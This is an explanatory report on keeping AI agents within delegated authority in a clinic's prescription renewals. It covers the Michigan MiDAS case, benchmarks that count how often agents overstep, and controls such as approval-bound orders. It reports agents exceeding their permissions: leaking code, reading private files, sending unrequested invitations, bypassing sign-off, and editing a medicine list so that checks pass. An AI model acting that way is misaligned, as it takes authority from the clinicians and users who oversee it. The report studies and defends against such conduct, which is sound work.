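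A gap is less of a problem if the agent points it out. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists several responses to missing information. An agent may ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on and flag its assumption, carry on without flagging it, or silently omit whatever depended on the missing fact. If the draft said "three refills (assumed)", Dr Koch could correct the number in seconds, but without the flag it looks as if the clinic had already settled it.

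People expect an assistant to work some things out without asking about every gap. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users never state. For example, someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. Mirsky and colleagues write that repeated approval requests burden the user. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to guess about format and ask about anything that changes the treatment or the date of the next review. Someone at the clinic then has to identify the fields that affect either one, and the number of refills is easy to overlook.

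Dr Koch's best chance to notice the choice of three refills is when she signs the prescription. The pharmacist who fills it has no reason to question the number. After that, the choice may go unnoticed until the refills run out.

### Starting points that nobody reopens

Suppose the man has lost 12 kilograms since last spring and his blood pressure is now 108/64. The clinic's rules require only that his pressure be below a limit, so he passes every check and the agent correctly prepares a renewal at the same dose. A doctor writing the prescription from scratch might ask whether he still needs that much lisinopril. But Dr Koch sees a completed renewal, checks it for errors, finds none and signs it. Even a careful reader might accept this draft, so the problem is separate from how closely people read what they approve.

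*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) shows how this can happen in ordinary workplaces. It is based on interviews with 16 workers in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half, and all the workers had used their AI system for at least three months. The systems included image-reading aids for radiologists, automated loan underwriting and shift scheduling. The study's definition of AI includes rule-based software, so these were not necessarily language-model agents.

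Lee and colleagues found the systems in three roles:

- As an **assistant**, the system suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, while clinicians made the final decision and answered for it.
- As an **arbiter**, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers.
- As a **manager**, it directed the work, or its recommendation became what everyone expected staff to follow.

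The manager role is the closest to Dr Koch's pre-filled renewal. A recruiting director said that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He could still disagree, but he would have to explain himself to his team, whereas agreeing required no explanation. A clinic could create the same imbalance by accident if its software prompted Dr Koch for a reason whenever she changed a draft but let her sign an unchanged one with a single click.

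In the arbiter role, workers didn't have even that freedom. The underwriting system approved or refused the loan, and a banker had to tell the applicant. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two applicants in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could tell the second was that he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen cases where a bankruptcy followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system hadn't accounted for the customer's circumstances, but they had little means of giving it that information.

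Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though authority has moved partly or fully to the AI. They treat whoever issues the decision as having authority. If authority instead means the right to settle the question, the bank presumably had it all along and exercised it through the software. Either way, the banker can neither change the refusal nor explain it.

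The sample is small, and each role came mainly from one industry, so the loan officers' needs might reflect banking as much as the arbiter role. Lee and colleagues also didn't interview customers, patients or the people who chose the systems. The study shows that these arrangements exist and what they are like to work in, but it cannot establish how common they are.

Nobody could tell from one file that a default has become a decision, because each signature is defensible. Someone would have to compare many files, for example to see whether Dr Koch changes doses less often than she did before the drafts arrived. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends tracking how often clinicians override an agent and warns that a rate near zero may mean the review has become a rubber stamp. It could also mean that the drafts are good, so someone still has to review a sample of them from scratch. The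 patient might be the first to notice a problem, if he started to feel dizzy when he stood up.

### Leaving things out

The agent could have read the "tickle" in the man's original request as a trivial remark instead of escalating it. The clinic's rule requires the agent to escalate when the meaning is unclear, but the agent also judges whether it is unclear. An agent that confidently misreads a message therefore follows the rule and sends nothing to the nurse, Amadi.

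The entry in his notes about the cough in March doesn't mention lisinopril. The agent is supposed to return passages about the drug, its dose or its side effects, so it follows its instructions when it leaves this one out. Dr Koch then receives an unsigned renewal with no problems listed. She decides to sign it, but the agent has already settled the important question of whether this man should discuss changing his drug.

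The omission is a decision because only the missing fact would have brought the question to a person. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change what someone decides even when every disclosed fact is true. Dr Koch could check every line of the summary against the record and find no mistake.

A preference for short answers can have a similar effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about their users, using 20 scenarios in which the user had to choose between options. An answer counted as "directive" if the judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With neutral stored information, at most 3% of answers were directive. Directive answers were more common when the memory contained cues that the user liked brevity, and most common when it contained a planted preference. The user saw the answer but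 not the stored line that had shaped it. If Dr Koch once told the agent to keep summaries short, she might not connect that request with the trade-offs missing from its summaries a year later.

To find an omission, someone has to compare what the agent had with what it passed on. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. Its labelling scheme marks a consequence, such as a charge or an irreversible effect, as absent if it exists but the agent doesn't disclose it when the user has to decide. A clinic could make the same comparison each month by having Lind read the full notes for a few dozen renewals that the agent passed as clean. Escalated cases wouldn't help, because someone has already looked at them. Without this check, the clinic would find an omission only if the patient complained again.

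### Thinner review

The clinic can also move the decision to the agent. At first, Dr Koch opens every renewal. By March the drafts have been good for weeks, so the clinic adds a button that approves 20 at a time. In June it moves Amadi to the vaccination desk for half of each day, and the agent starts to wait longer for answers to its questions. In September a manager clears the backlog by letting the agent's account sign any renewal that passes every check. Each change has a sensible reason, but together they result in the agent prescribing.

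According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, gaps in oversight often arise without anyone deciding on them, because hospitals pilot a tool and expand it before updating their rules. The people who approve each change are in the best position to notice a gap before the change takes effect. But the manager who grants the permission in September may not know about the button or about Amadi's hours. Someone would have to keep a single record of who still reviews what, and compare it with the original role table whenever anything changed.

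### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency removed human review more abruptly. Between 2013 and 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS was rule-based software, not a language-model agent, and followed what the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The failure came from how the agency assigned the decision, which could happen with any technology.

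The agency was under financial pressure. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But CSG proposed that the system only recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even this safer design would have made agreeing easier than disagreeing.

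The agency chose full automation for many cases. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS made a finding of fraud by default. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said that they had not meant to give false information. The software then issued the notices, demanded repayment with a penalty, and could later intercept tax refunds and garnish wages. Fraud requires intent, and the court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

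These automatic findings ran from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 flagged cases. The 93% error rate comes from an early review of some of them (22,427, according to the Associated Press, 2017).

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a better figure, based on 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000. An investigator had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The agency said that in most reversed cases the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.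 It had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, MiDAS was worst at judging intent, the part of the decision that most needed a person.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Still, 44% is a terrible result for human review. One possible reason, according to the court record, is that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees. The record also shows how easily an organisation can credit a person with a machine's decision. An agency witness reviewed one claimant's file and said that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the status changes in the file were labelled "batch", which meant they were automatic, and they had happened within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

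It is less clear whether the agency cut staff because of MiDAS. Bridge Magazine reported that the agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, a year before installing the system, and described the computer as essentially their replacement. But Michigan Public (2012), reporting at the time, put the number at 432 and linked the layoffs to falling unemployment, which had reduced the need for federally funded temporary staff. Either way, fewer people remained to answer calls from claimants asking what they had done.

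Of the people who could reverse a finding, the first to notice the problem were judges outside the agency. On 29 April 2014, an administrative law judge threw out a finding against a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. Other judges reached similar conclusions that summer, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings. But appeals could correct only one case at a time, and only for people who knew about the finding against them. Many of the accused learned much later. Jason Doss, who worked for Ford, told Bridge Magazine that he found out in March 2015, when he saw that the state had taken part of his pay.

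### Does reordering a queue count as a decision?

Suppose an agent only sorts Dr Koch's queue. It writes no drafts and removes nothing, and she can open any request. On a typical day there are 40 requests, and she gets through about 25.

There is a good case that the agent decides nothing. Dr Koch still makes every choice about every patient, and she can restore the order of arrival with one click. Every queue has some order, and nobody would call first come, first served a medical decision, although it also makes people wait. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* seems to take a similar view, since its table of controls makes human approval optional when an agent routes a message to a clinical queue but requires a clinician to attest to any message the agent drafts for a patient.

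On the other side, a low rank matters to the patients whose 15 requests Dr Koch doesn't reach, because they have to wait until tomorrow, or until Monday if today is Friday. A man with one tablet left could go without his drug for two days. To rank him, the agent has to weigh his shortage against, say, another patient's dizziness, and a doctor would call that triage. The comparison with the clock is also weaker than it looks, because the clinic chose arrival order and can explain it to anyone who asks, but may have no good answer if a patient asks why an agent put her thirty-first.

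A pattern in decisions over time may matter more than any one day's decisions. A worker on an automated schedule told Lee and colleagues that one coworker was "always, always at the bar", and wondered whether the system had rated her as faster or better. A single assignment would not have raised the question. Similarly, an agent might regularly rank patients lower because they write short messages or make mistakes in English. Dr Koch would have trouble noticing this from the queue, since each day's order could look reasonable.

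The argument for calling the ranking a decision seems stronger whenever the queue is longer than the time available. If Dr Koch finishes all 40 requests by noon, the order makes little difference. If she doesn't, the agent is choosing who waits, and the clinic should treat the ranking as a step that needs a named human. She could approve the criteria in advance, and fixed software could move any patient with fewer than three days of tablets left to the top. The clinic would also have to monitor the length of the queue, because if a colleague went on leave and the 40 requests became 70, the agent would be making many more of these choices without any change to its instructions or permissions.

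## How often do agents exceed their authority in tests?

Researchers can test whether an agent exceeds its authority by giving it a job, listing some actions the job doesn't cover and counting how often the agent takes one. This works for actions that leave a record, such as cancelling a prescription or filling a gap in the instructions by sharing a file with everyone. It misses cases where nobody reconsiders a default, an agent leaves a fact out of a summary, or reviewers have become less careful over time.

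Two large benchmarks measuring how often agents exceed their authority appeared in the autumn of 2026. Agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs in one, and the most capable models did so in roughly half of runs in the other. Their designers chose the tasks very differently, and neither figure can be used to predict how often agents would overstep in a clinic.

### Real cases turned into tests

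To build AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what someone asked of it. The cases came from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. The researchers derived an authorization contract from each case, listing an instruction, completion criteria and out-of-authorization actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts the user's code in a forum reply. Under the contract, this run counts as both complete and out of authorization.

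Another 242 tasks came from changing one feature of a case at a time: the setting, the stakes of the forbidden action or the pressure on the agent. The full set of 286 tasks covers ten areas of life, and 26 of the tasks concern healthcare.

Each task runs in a mock environment where the agent can finish the job properly, but no access control stops it from taking the forbidden action. A second language model plays the user. It replies only when the agent contacts it, approves any request that is in scope, refuses any that isn't, and never warns the agent in advance.

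The agents ran on four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort. Each of these settings ran in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The resulting 24 configurations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another language model judged the results. A person independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with that model's judgments on completion in all 100 and on authorization in 97.

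Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates were similar across harnesses, but a particular model's rate could vary. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A hospital that chose a product based on its model's published rate might therefore get a different rate.

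Agents overstepped their authority about as often in runs they completed (19.1%) as in runs they didn't (19.7%, or 106 of 537). In one failed run, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there and then ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration. If each run had carried an independent one-in-five chance of overstepping, the figure would have been nearly half. Agents that overstep on a task therefore seem to tend to do so again on the same task, so a clinic could expect to find many of the problems by trying out its own tasks a few times beforehand.

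### Reasoning, harm and pressure

Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), but two of the models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Higher effort might be worth trying with a particular model, but it doesn't lower the rate for every model.

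Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as losing money or exposing private information. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when harm was at stake. More than a third of all the overstepping happened in tasks without direct harm, so a benchmark that scored only damage would have missed it.

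Another 87 pairs compared malicious pressure, such as a planted command or a forged approval, with ordinary pressure. Ordinary pressure might be a vague instruction, a shortcut around the proper route, or someone without authority saying that an extra action would be kind. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), and all four models showed this pattern. One likely reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, but ordinary pressure doesn't look like an attack.

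### Agents that asked first

The agents could contact the user at any time, and they did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of life, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs where the agent had contacted the user.

This doesn't prove that asking helps, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly when the boundary was easy to see, and might have stayed within it anyway. The adjustment doesn't account for how visible the boundary was in each task. Also, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user more than any other model, in 45.6% of runs, but overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (17.9% against 15.4%).

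The simulated user also makes asking look better than it might be in practice. It is always available, never tires and turns down every forbidden proposal it recognises. A nurse with 40 messages waiting might answer "fine, go ahead" to such a proposal. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit.

The timing of the questions, however, suggests that asking in advance could be more protective than the 14.0% indicates. In 313 runs the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, but in 214 of them it asked only after it had first overstepped. Those questions came too late to prevent the first violation, yet most of them still counted as consultation before completion. An experiment that required agents to ask at randomly chosen points would measure the effect of asking better.

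### A boundary with four parts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests for similar behaviour without any attackers. The paper defines an agent's authority by four limits: the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may carry on or keep things afterwards. A run counts as drift if the agent takes even one action outside any of these limits in pursuit of the user's goal, without an outsider's instruction.

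In one of the tasks, a user named Priya wants a poll to find a time for a planning meeting. The agent should create the poll, close it once four people have voted and tell her the winning time, which takes three tool calls. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this but also fetched the voters' profiles (outside D), sent calendar invitations in Priya's name (outside S) and saved a summary of the poll. It told her about the invitations and the summary as if they were part of the job, and offered to post the result to Slack. Scheduling a later reminder, which another tool allowed, would have been outside H.

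The polling service had returned a field marking a calendar invitation as "recommended", and the agent acted on it. But Priya had also asked for follow-up that felt "appropriate" to the team's usual style, which some people would take as permission to send invitations. The vagueness was deliberate, because Cao and colleagues had the model that revised their tasks add an underspecified request of this kind when an instruction left too little room for drift. Some of what they count as drift therefore depends on unwritten office norms, and a real Priya might judge it differently. AuthorizationBench has less of this problem in its 44 original tasks, since each is based on a case in which an outside source had already treated the action as out of bounds.

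### Success, drift and clean success

The Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, none of them healthcare. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and evaluated 25,207 runs, using four main measures:

- The **task success rate** (TSR) is the share of runs that produce what the user asked for.
- The **drift rate** (DR) is the share of runs with at least one action outside the boundary.
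- The **compliant success rate** (CSR) is the share of runs that succeed without drift.
- The **compliance-conditional success rate** (CCSR) is the share of drift-free runs that succeed, so CCSR = CSR / (1 − DR).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a TSR of 0.923, a DR of 0.571 and a CSR of 0.399. Out of 1,000 runs, then, it would complete the task in 923 and drift in 571. It would complete the task without drift in 399, which leaves 524 runs with both success and drift, 47 with drift alone and 30 with neither. The number of drift-free runs is 1,000 − 571 = 429, and 399 / 429 gives a CCSR of about 0.93. (The published value is 0.928, and rounding can explain the difference.)

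Multiplying the success rate (0.923) by the share of runs without drift (0.429) gives 0.396, which is close to the true CSR. But this shortcut works only if success and drift are unrelated, so Cao and colleagues count the successful runs without drift directly.

| Model | TSR | DR | CSR | CCSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.399 | 0.928 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.825 | 0.236 | 0.627 | 0.819 |
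| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.259 |

Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest drift rate of the 13 models, mainly because it did so little. For example, an agent that fails to create the poll doesn't reach the suggestion about invitations. Even in its drift-free runs, the model completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Ranking models by drift rate alone would therefore favor the one that fails most often.

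The same thing can happen when a developer changes the program around a model. A framework that separates planning from execution cut the drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 0.61 to 0.08, but the model's success rate also fell, from 0.93 to 0.24.

The six most capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five from the Qwen family, all completed more than 90% of their runs and had drift rates from 0.43 to 0.61. Ministral-3-14B completed fewer tasks than any of them but had the most clean successes of all 13 models.

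Most of the tasks could be completed without drift. Cao and colleagues looked at eight models, each with four attempts at every task, and at least one run succeeded without drift on 86.18% of the tasks they analysed (555 of 644). The models completed 35 of the remaining 89 tasks only with drift, and never completed the other 54. However, one success in up to 32 attempts is an easy standard to meet, and on average about a third of the runs on a task were clean. A person who audited 20 of the benchmark's tasks also judged that the intended clean route met the design rules in only 14.

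### Do more capable agents overstep more?

The two benchmarks seem to disagree on whether agents that complete more tasks also exceed their authority more often. Success and drift have a correlation of 0.858 across the 13 models in the Authorization Drift Benchmark, but completion and overstepping have a correlation of zero across the 24 configurations in AuthorizationBench.

Much of the difference probably comes from the range of models tested. Cao and colleagues included three weaker models from the Llama family, which completed 27%, 39% and 63% of their runs. The temptations in that study's tasks appear only after the agent has taken some correct steps, so a weak model often doesn't reach them. In AuthorizationBench, three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks and the fourth completed 83%, so nearly every agent was competent enough to reach the forbidden action.

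The benchmarks' results agree much more closely for models of similar ability. The six most capable models tested by Cao and colleagues had almost the same success rate, but their drift rates differed by 17 percentage points. After adjustment for model family and area, successful runs were no more likely to contain drift than failed ones. It seems that an agent needs some competence to overstep, but beyond that point its competence does little to predict whether it will stay within its authority.

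*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 web-security tasks in which an agent could reach the goal only by going outside the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs.

Developers also find this problem in their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model tended to act beyond the scope users had authorized without checking with them, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The same tests showed that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

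### Why the rates don't carry over to a clinic

The 19.2% rate doesn't imply that a clinic's agent handling 500 renewals a day would take 96 unauthorized actions, because every task in AuthorizationBench contains some pressure to overstep, and many real renewals contain none. The rate also describes agents with no controls to stop them, whereas a clinic can block some actions outright.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark selects for temptation even more strongly. Its automated check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. When a task failed the check, a model revised it, sometimes by making the temptation stronger. After three rounds, a person reviewed the tasks that still failed. Most of the finished tasks offer six separate chances to drift. This probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks' rates. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress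 test and say it doesn't estimate how common drift is in ordinary use.

A model's rate can also vary widely between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 15.4% of its AuthorizationBench runs. It exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases in an internal OpenAI test, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. The test was modelled on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The newer GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions in that test. The internal test results are OpenAI's own figures for a single scenario, so they don't establish that GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permissions elsewhere.

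Both benchmarks use a language model for some judgements. In AuthorizationBench, the model judges both completion and authorization. In one test, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human reviewer called this overstepping, but the model treated the extra details as context. The Authorization Drift Benchmark matches each action against a list to detect drift, which avoids such disputes, and uses a model only to judge success. Both benchmarks could also undercount overstepping, since each looks only for listed actions.

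AuthorizationBench also stops an agent after five minutes or 35 turns, so it can't measure how an agent behaves over months in the same inbox. Companies release new models faster than researchers can test them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and neither benchmark includes it.

### Tests in clinical record systems

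A search found no test of unauthorized actions in a clinical record system, though one may exist. The clinical tests it found measure other things.

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians and a mock server with the de-identified records of 100 patients. An agent can look up information or submit an order. The grader compares the agent's answers with reference answers and checks its orders against rules. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses this environment and notes that only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so it adds 15 about replacing potassium or magnesium. The grading checks whether an order is correct, not whether the agent had the authority to place it.

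*PhysicianBench* (2026) gives the agent that authority from the start. It instructs the agent to place orders, send messages and schedule appointments, and scores whether the agent completes the task. An agent that prescribed on its own, which Dr Koch's clinic forbids, would be following the test's instructions.

Two other test sets cover escalation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores agents that talk to patients, partly on whether they recognise when a clinician should take over. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing authority, because an agent that fails to escalate keeps a decision that belonged to a person. It expands 40 invented situations into 400 controlled variants. But a single author wrote the correct answers and no clinician checked them, so a good score means agreement with that author's policy. The study's escalation controller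 had a false-escalation rate of 7% to 17%, which would create extra work for clinicians.

With few changes, MedAgentBench could probably test whether agents exceed their authority, since its server already receives every order they submit. Someone would have to list, for each task, the orders that nobody had asked for. An agent told only to look up a patient's latest potassium result would then fail if it found the level low and ordered a supplement, even at the right dose.

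## What keeps an agent within its assigned role?

Agents in AuthorizationBench exceeded their authority in about a fifth of runs, and nothing in the test environment blocked them. To keep an agent within its role, a clinic can describe the role in the agent's instructions and set up its software to block actions outside that role.

### Telling an agent its role and enforcing it

The clinic whose agent answered the ibuprofen question could add "never reply to patients" to the agent's instructions. The model would read that sentence along with the patients' messages and the rest of its input, and would usually follow it. The clinic could instead remove the agent's ability to send messages. The agent might still write a reply, but it could not deliver one, whatever it had read or concluded.

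Agents can also lose instructions. On long jobs, agent programs often condense the earlier conversation to save space, which can drop a restriction that someone added partway through. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping authorization in a lasting record outside the prompt instead of inferring it from the transcript. It cites a method that tracks which permissions depend on which part of the user's request, so if the user withdraws half of the request, the software can revoke only the permissions that came with that half. In tests with three models on two tasks, this method made the agents' actions safer and improved their success at the tasks.

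An agent may be technically able to do things it does not have permission to do. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not put them back. The booking system evidently accepted the change, but the user had not approved it. In its warning about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such actions more likely.

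An account's permissions cannot define the agent's role, because whoever set them up may have saved time by granting more access than the agent needs. The clinic has to write the role down first and then limit the permissions to what the role requires. It still needs the instructions, because permissions cannot make an agent quote the patient's own words.

### An account with few rights

Each agent needs its own account. Amazon's Kiro got past a two-person sign-off because it was working with an engineer's access. If the agent has a separate account, the clinic can give it fewer rights than any employee has and can switch it off without locking anyone else out. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. It separates identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorization, which determines which actions the agent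 may take on its own.

The US standards agency NIST (2026) has asked for comments on how to identify, authorize and audit AI agents. Its proposed project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In the clinic, a log entry might read "renewal agent, on behalf of Lind".

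The account should have the least access the task needs. Agents usually have much more. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task calls for it. One difficulty is that a language model can do many different jobs, so nobody can read its needs off its code as they might for an ordinary program. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* defines least access at several levels, which for the renewal agent could mean:

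- which tools it can see (none for sending messages)
- whether the current step needs the tool (no drafting until the software has checked the test results)
- what the tool may act on (this patient and the drug in the request)
- how much data comes back (letters since the last renewal, without the patient's address)
- what a helper agent inherits (one that searches letters cannot create drafts)

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) is about how permissions that look harmless when each agent is considered separately can combine to let an agent do more than its own permissions allow. Suppose the renewal agent can write notes that a reminder agent reads, and the reminder agent can text patients. The renewal agent can then in effect text patients too. Someone has to look at all the clinic's agents together to notice this.

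The renewal agent should have write access only to drafts. The pharmacy's system shouldn't act on these drafts, and patients shouldn't be able to see them on the clinic's website. In particular, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the medicine list, because the software reads that list when it checks the renewal rules. By tidying the list, the agent could turn a fail into a pass without anyone changing the rules. *PegasusAI Studio* guards against a similar problem. Its agents can freely edit files in the user's project, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, since such a write could change the agent's own permission settings.

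### A closed list, escalation and logs

Software that enforces a closed list of permitted actions refuses any action not on the list. Such a list would have stopped the agent from cancelling the 10 mg tablets, even if nobody had foreseen that it might try.

A less strict version sends unlisted actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate", where software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The cancellation would have gone to Lind for approval.

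Agents also come across new requests while they work. A hospital letter might include the sentence "please stop the 10 mg tablets". *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system that writes a contract from the user's original request, listing the permitted effects, operations and objects. Anything the agent reads later can fill in details, such as which prescription the request concerns, but cannot give it more authority. The agent could show Lind the letter but would still have no authority to cancel the prescription.

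Escalation needs written conditions, and the clinic should let software trigger as many escalations as possible. Software can test for a missing potassium result, a blood pressure above the limit or the word "swelling" in a message, but the agent still has to judge whether a message is "unclear". Dinc and Ardic call for definite stop points that hold regardless of what the agent recommends, and clear routes for cases outside its scope. The clinic also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an escalation. For example, the renewal could stay unsigned and pass to the doctor on call after four hours.

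Dinc and Ardic want logs to show which actions an agent initiated, which ones a clinician approved, and why anyone departed from the agent's recommendation. They would count an order outside the agent's authorized scope as a violation even when it was clinically appropriate, and a clinic can only identify such violations if the log shows who placed the order. Logs should also include failed attempts. If the agent tried to cancel prescriptions 30 times in a month, Lind would want to know whether the agent is misbehaving or its role is too narrow. A log doesn't prevent violations, though, and it is little use if nobody reads it or if the agent can edit it.

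### The approval-bound order

An agent with draft-only access can't issue an order, but the order that reaches the pharmacy may still differ from the one Dr Koch approved. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that details can change between the plan and its execution, so an approval may cover an earlier version of the action. They propose attaching the authority to one exact, final action, and refusing it or deciding again if anything relevant changes.

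For the clinic, the rule is that software issues an order only if a named clinician has approved that exact order and it has not changed since:

```
approve(order, clinician):
    require clinician is a named, licensed prescriber
    show clinician every field of order
    require clinician signs with her own credentials
    save approval: clinician, fingerprint(order), expiry, unused

issue(order):
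    copy = locked copy of order
    find approval that matches fingerprint(copy)
    if none, or expired, or used:
        block, log the attempt, notify the clinician
    else:
        mark approval as used
        send copy to pharmacy
        log copy, clinician and time
```

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from every field of the order, including the patient and the order number, so changing the dose from 20 mg to 10 mg produces a different code. The agent can't complete `approve` because it has no prescriber's credentials. Only `issue` connects to the pharmacy.

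Suppose a 66-year-old woman asks to renew her lisinopril. Her results pass, the agent finds no problems, and it queues an unsigned order for 90 tablets of 20 mg, one a day, with three refills. At 10:10 Dr Koch opens the order, cuts the refills to one because she wants to see the patient in six months, and signs. The software saves the fingerprint of the order as she signed it, with one refill.

The clinic sends its orders every half hour. At 10:20 the pharmacy reports that it has run out of 20 mg tablets. The agent still has the order open in a working copy, so it changes the order to two 10 mg tablets a day and saves it. The daily dose is the same, and a pharmacist might well have suggested the change. But at 10:30 `issue` calculates the order's new fingerprint, finds no approval that matches it and blocks the order. Dr Koch gets a notice with both versions side by side. She approves the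 new one at 11:15, and it goes out at 11:30.

The block didn't depend on whether the change was good. It delayed the patient by an hour, and Dr Koch had to look at the order twice. A better system would also lock an order once she had signed it, so that the agent couldn't edit it, and the fingerprint would catch any edit that got past the lock.

The United States already has a rule much like this for electronic prescriptions of controlled substances, such as opioids. In eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, *§ 1311.120 Electronic prescription application requirements* requires the software to show the prescriber the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity, the directions and any refills. Only the prescriber named on the prescription may sign it, and changing the required information after she signs cancels the prescription. *§ 1311.140 Requirements for signing a controlled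 substance prescription* requires these details to stay on the screen while she signs with two-factor authentication, and forbids transmitting a prescription without that signature. She may sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready, so a button that approves 20 patients' renewals together would break the rule. Lisinopril isn't a controlled substance, but a clinic could use the same design for it.

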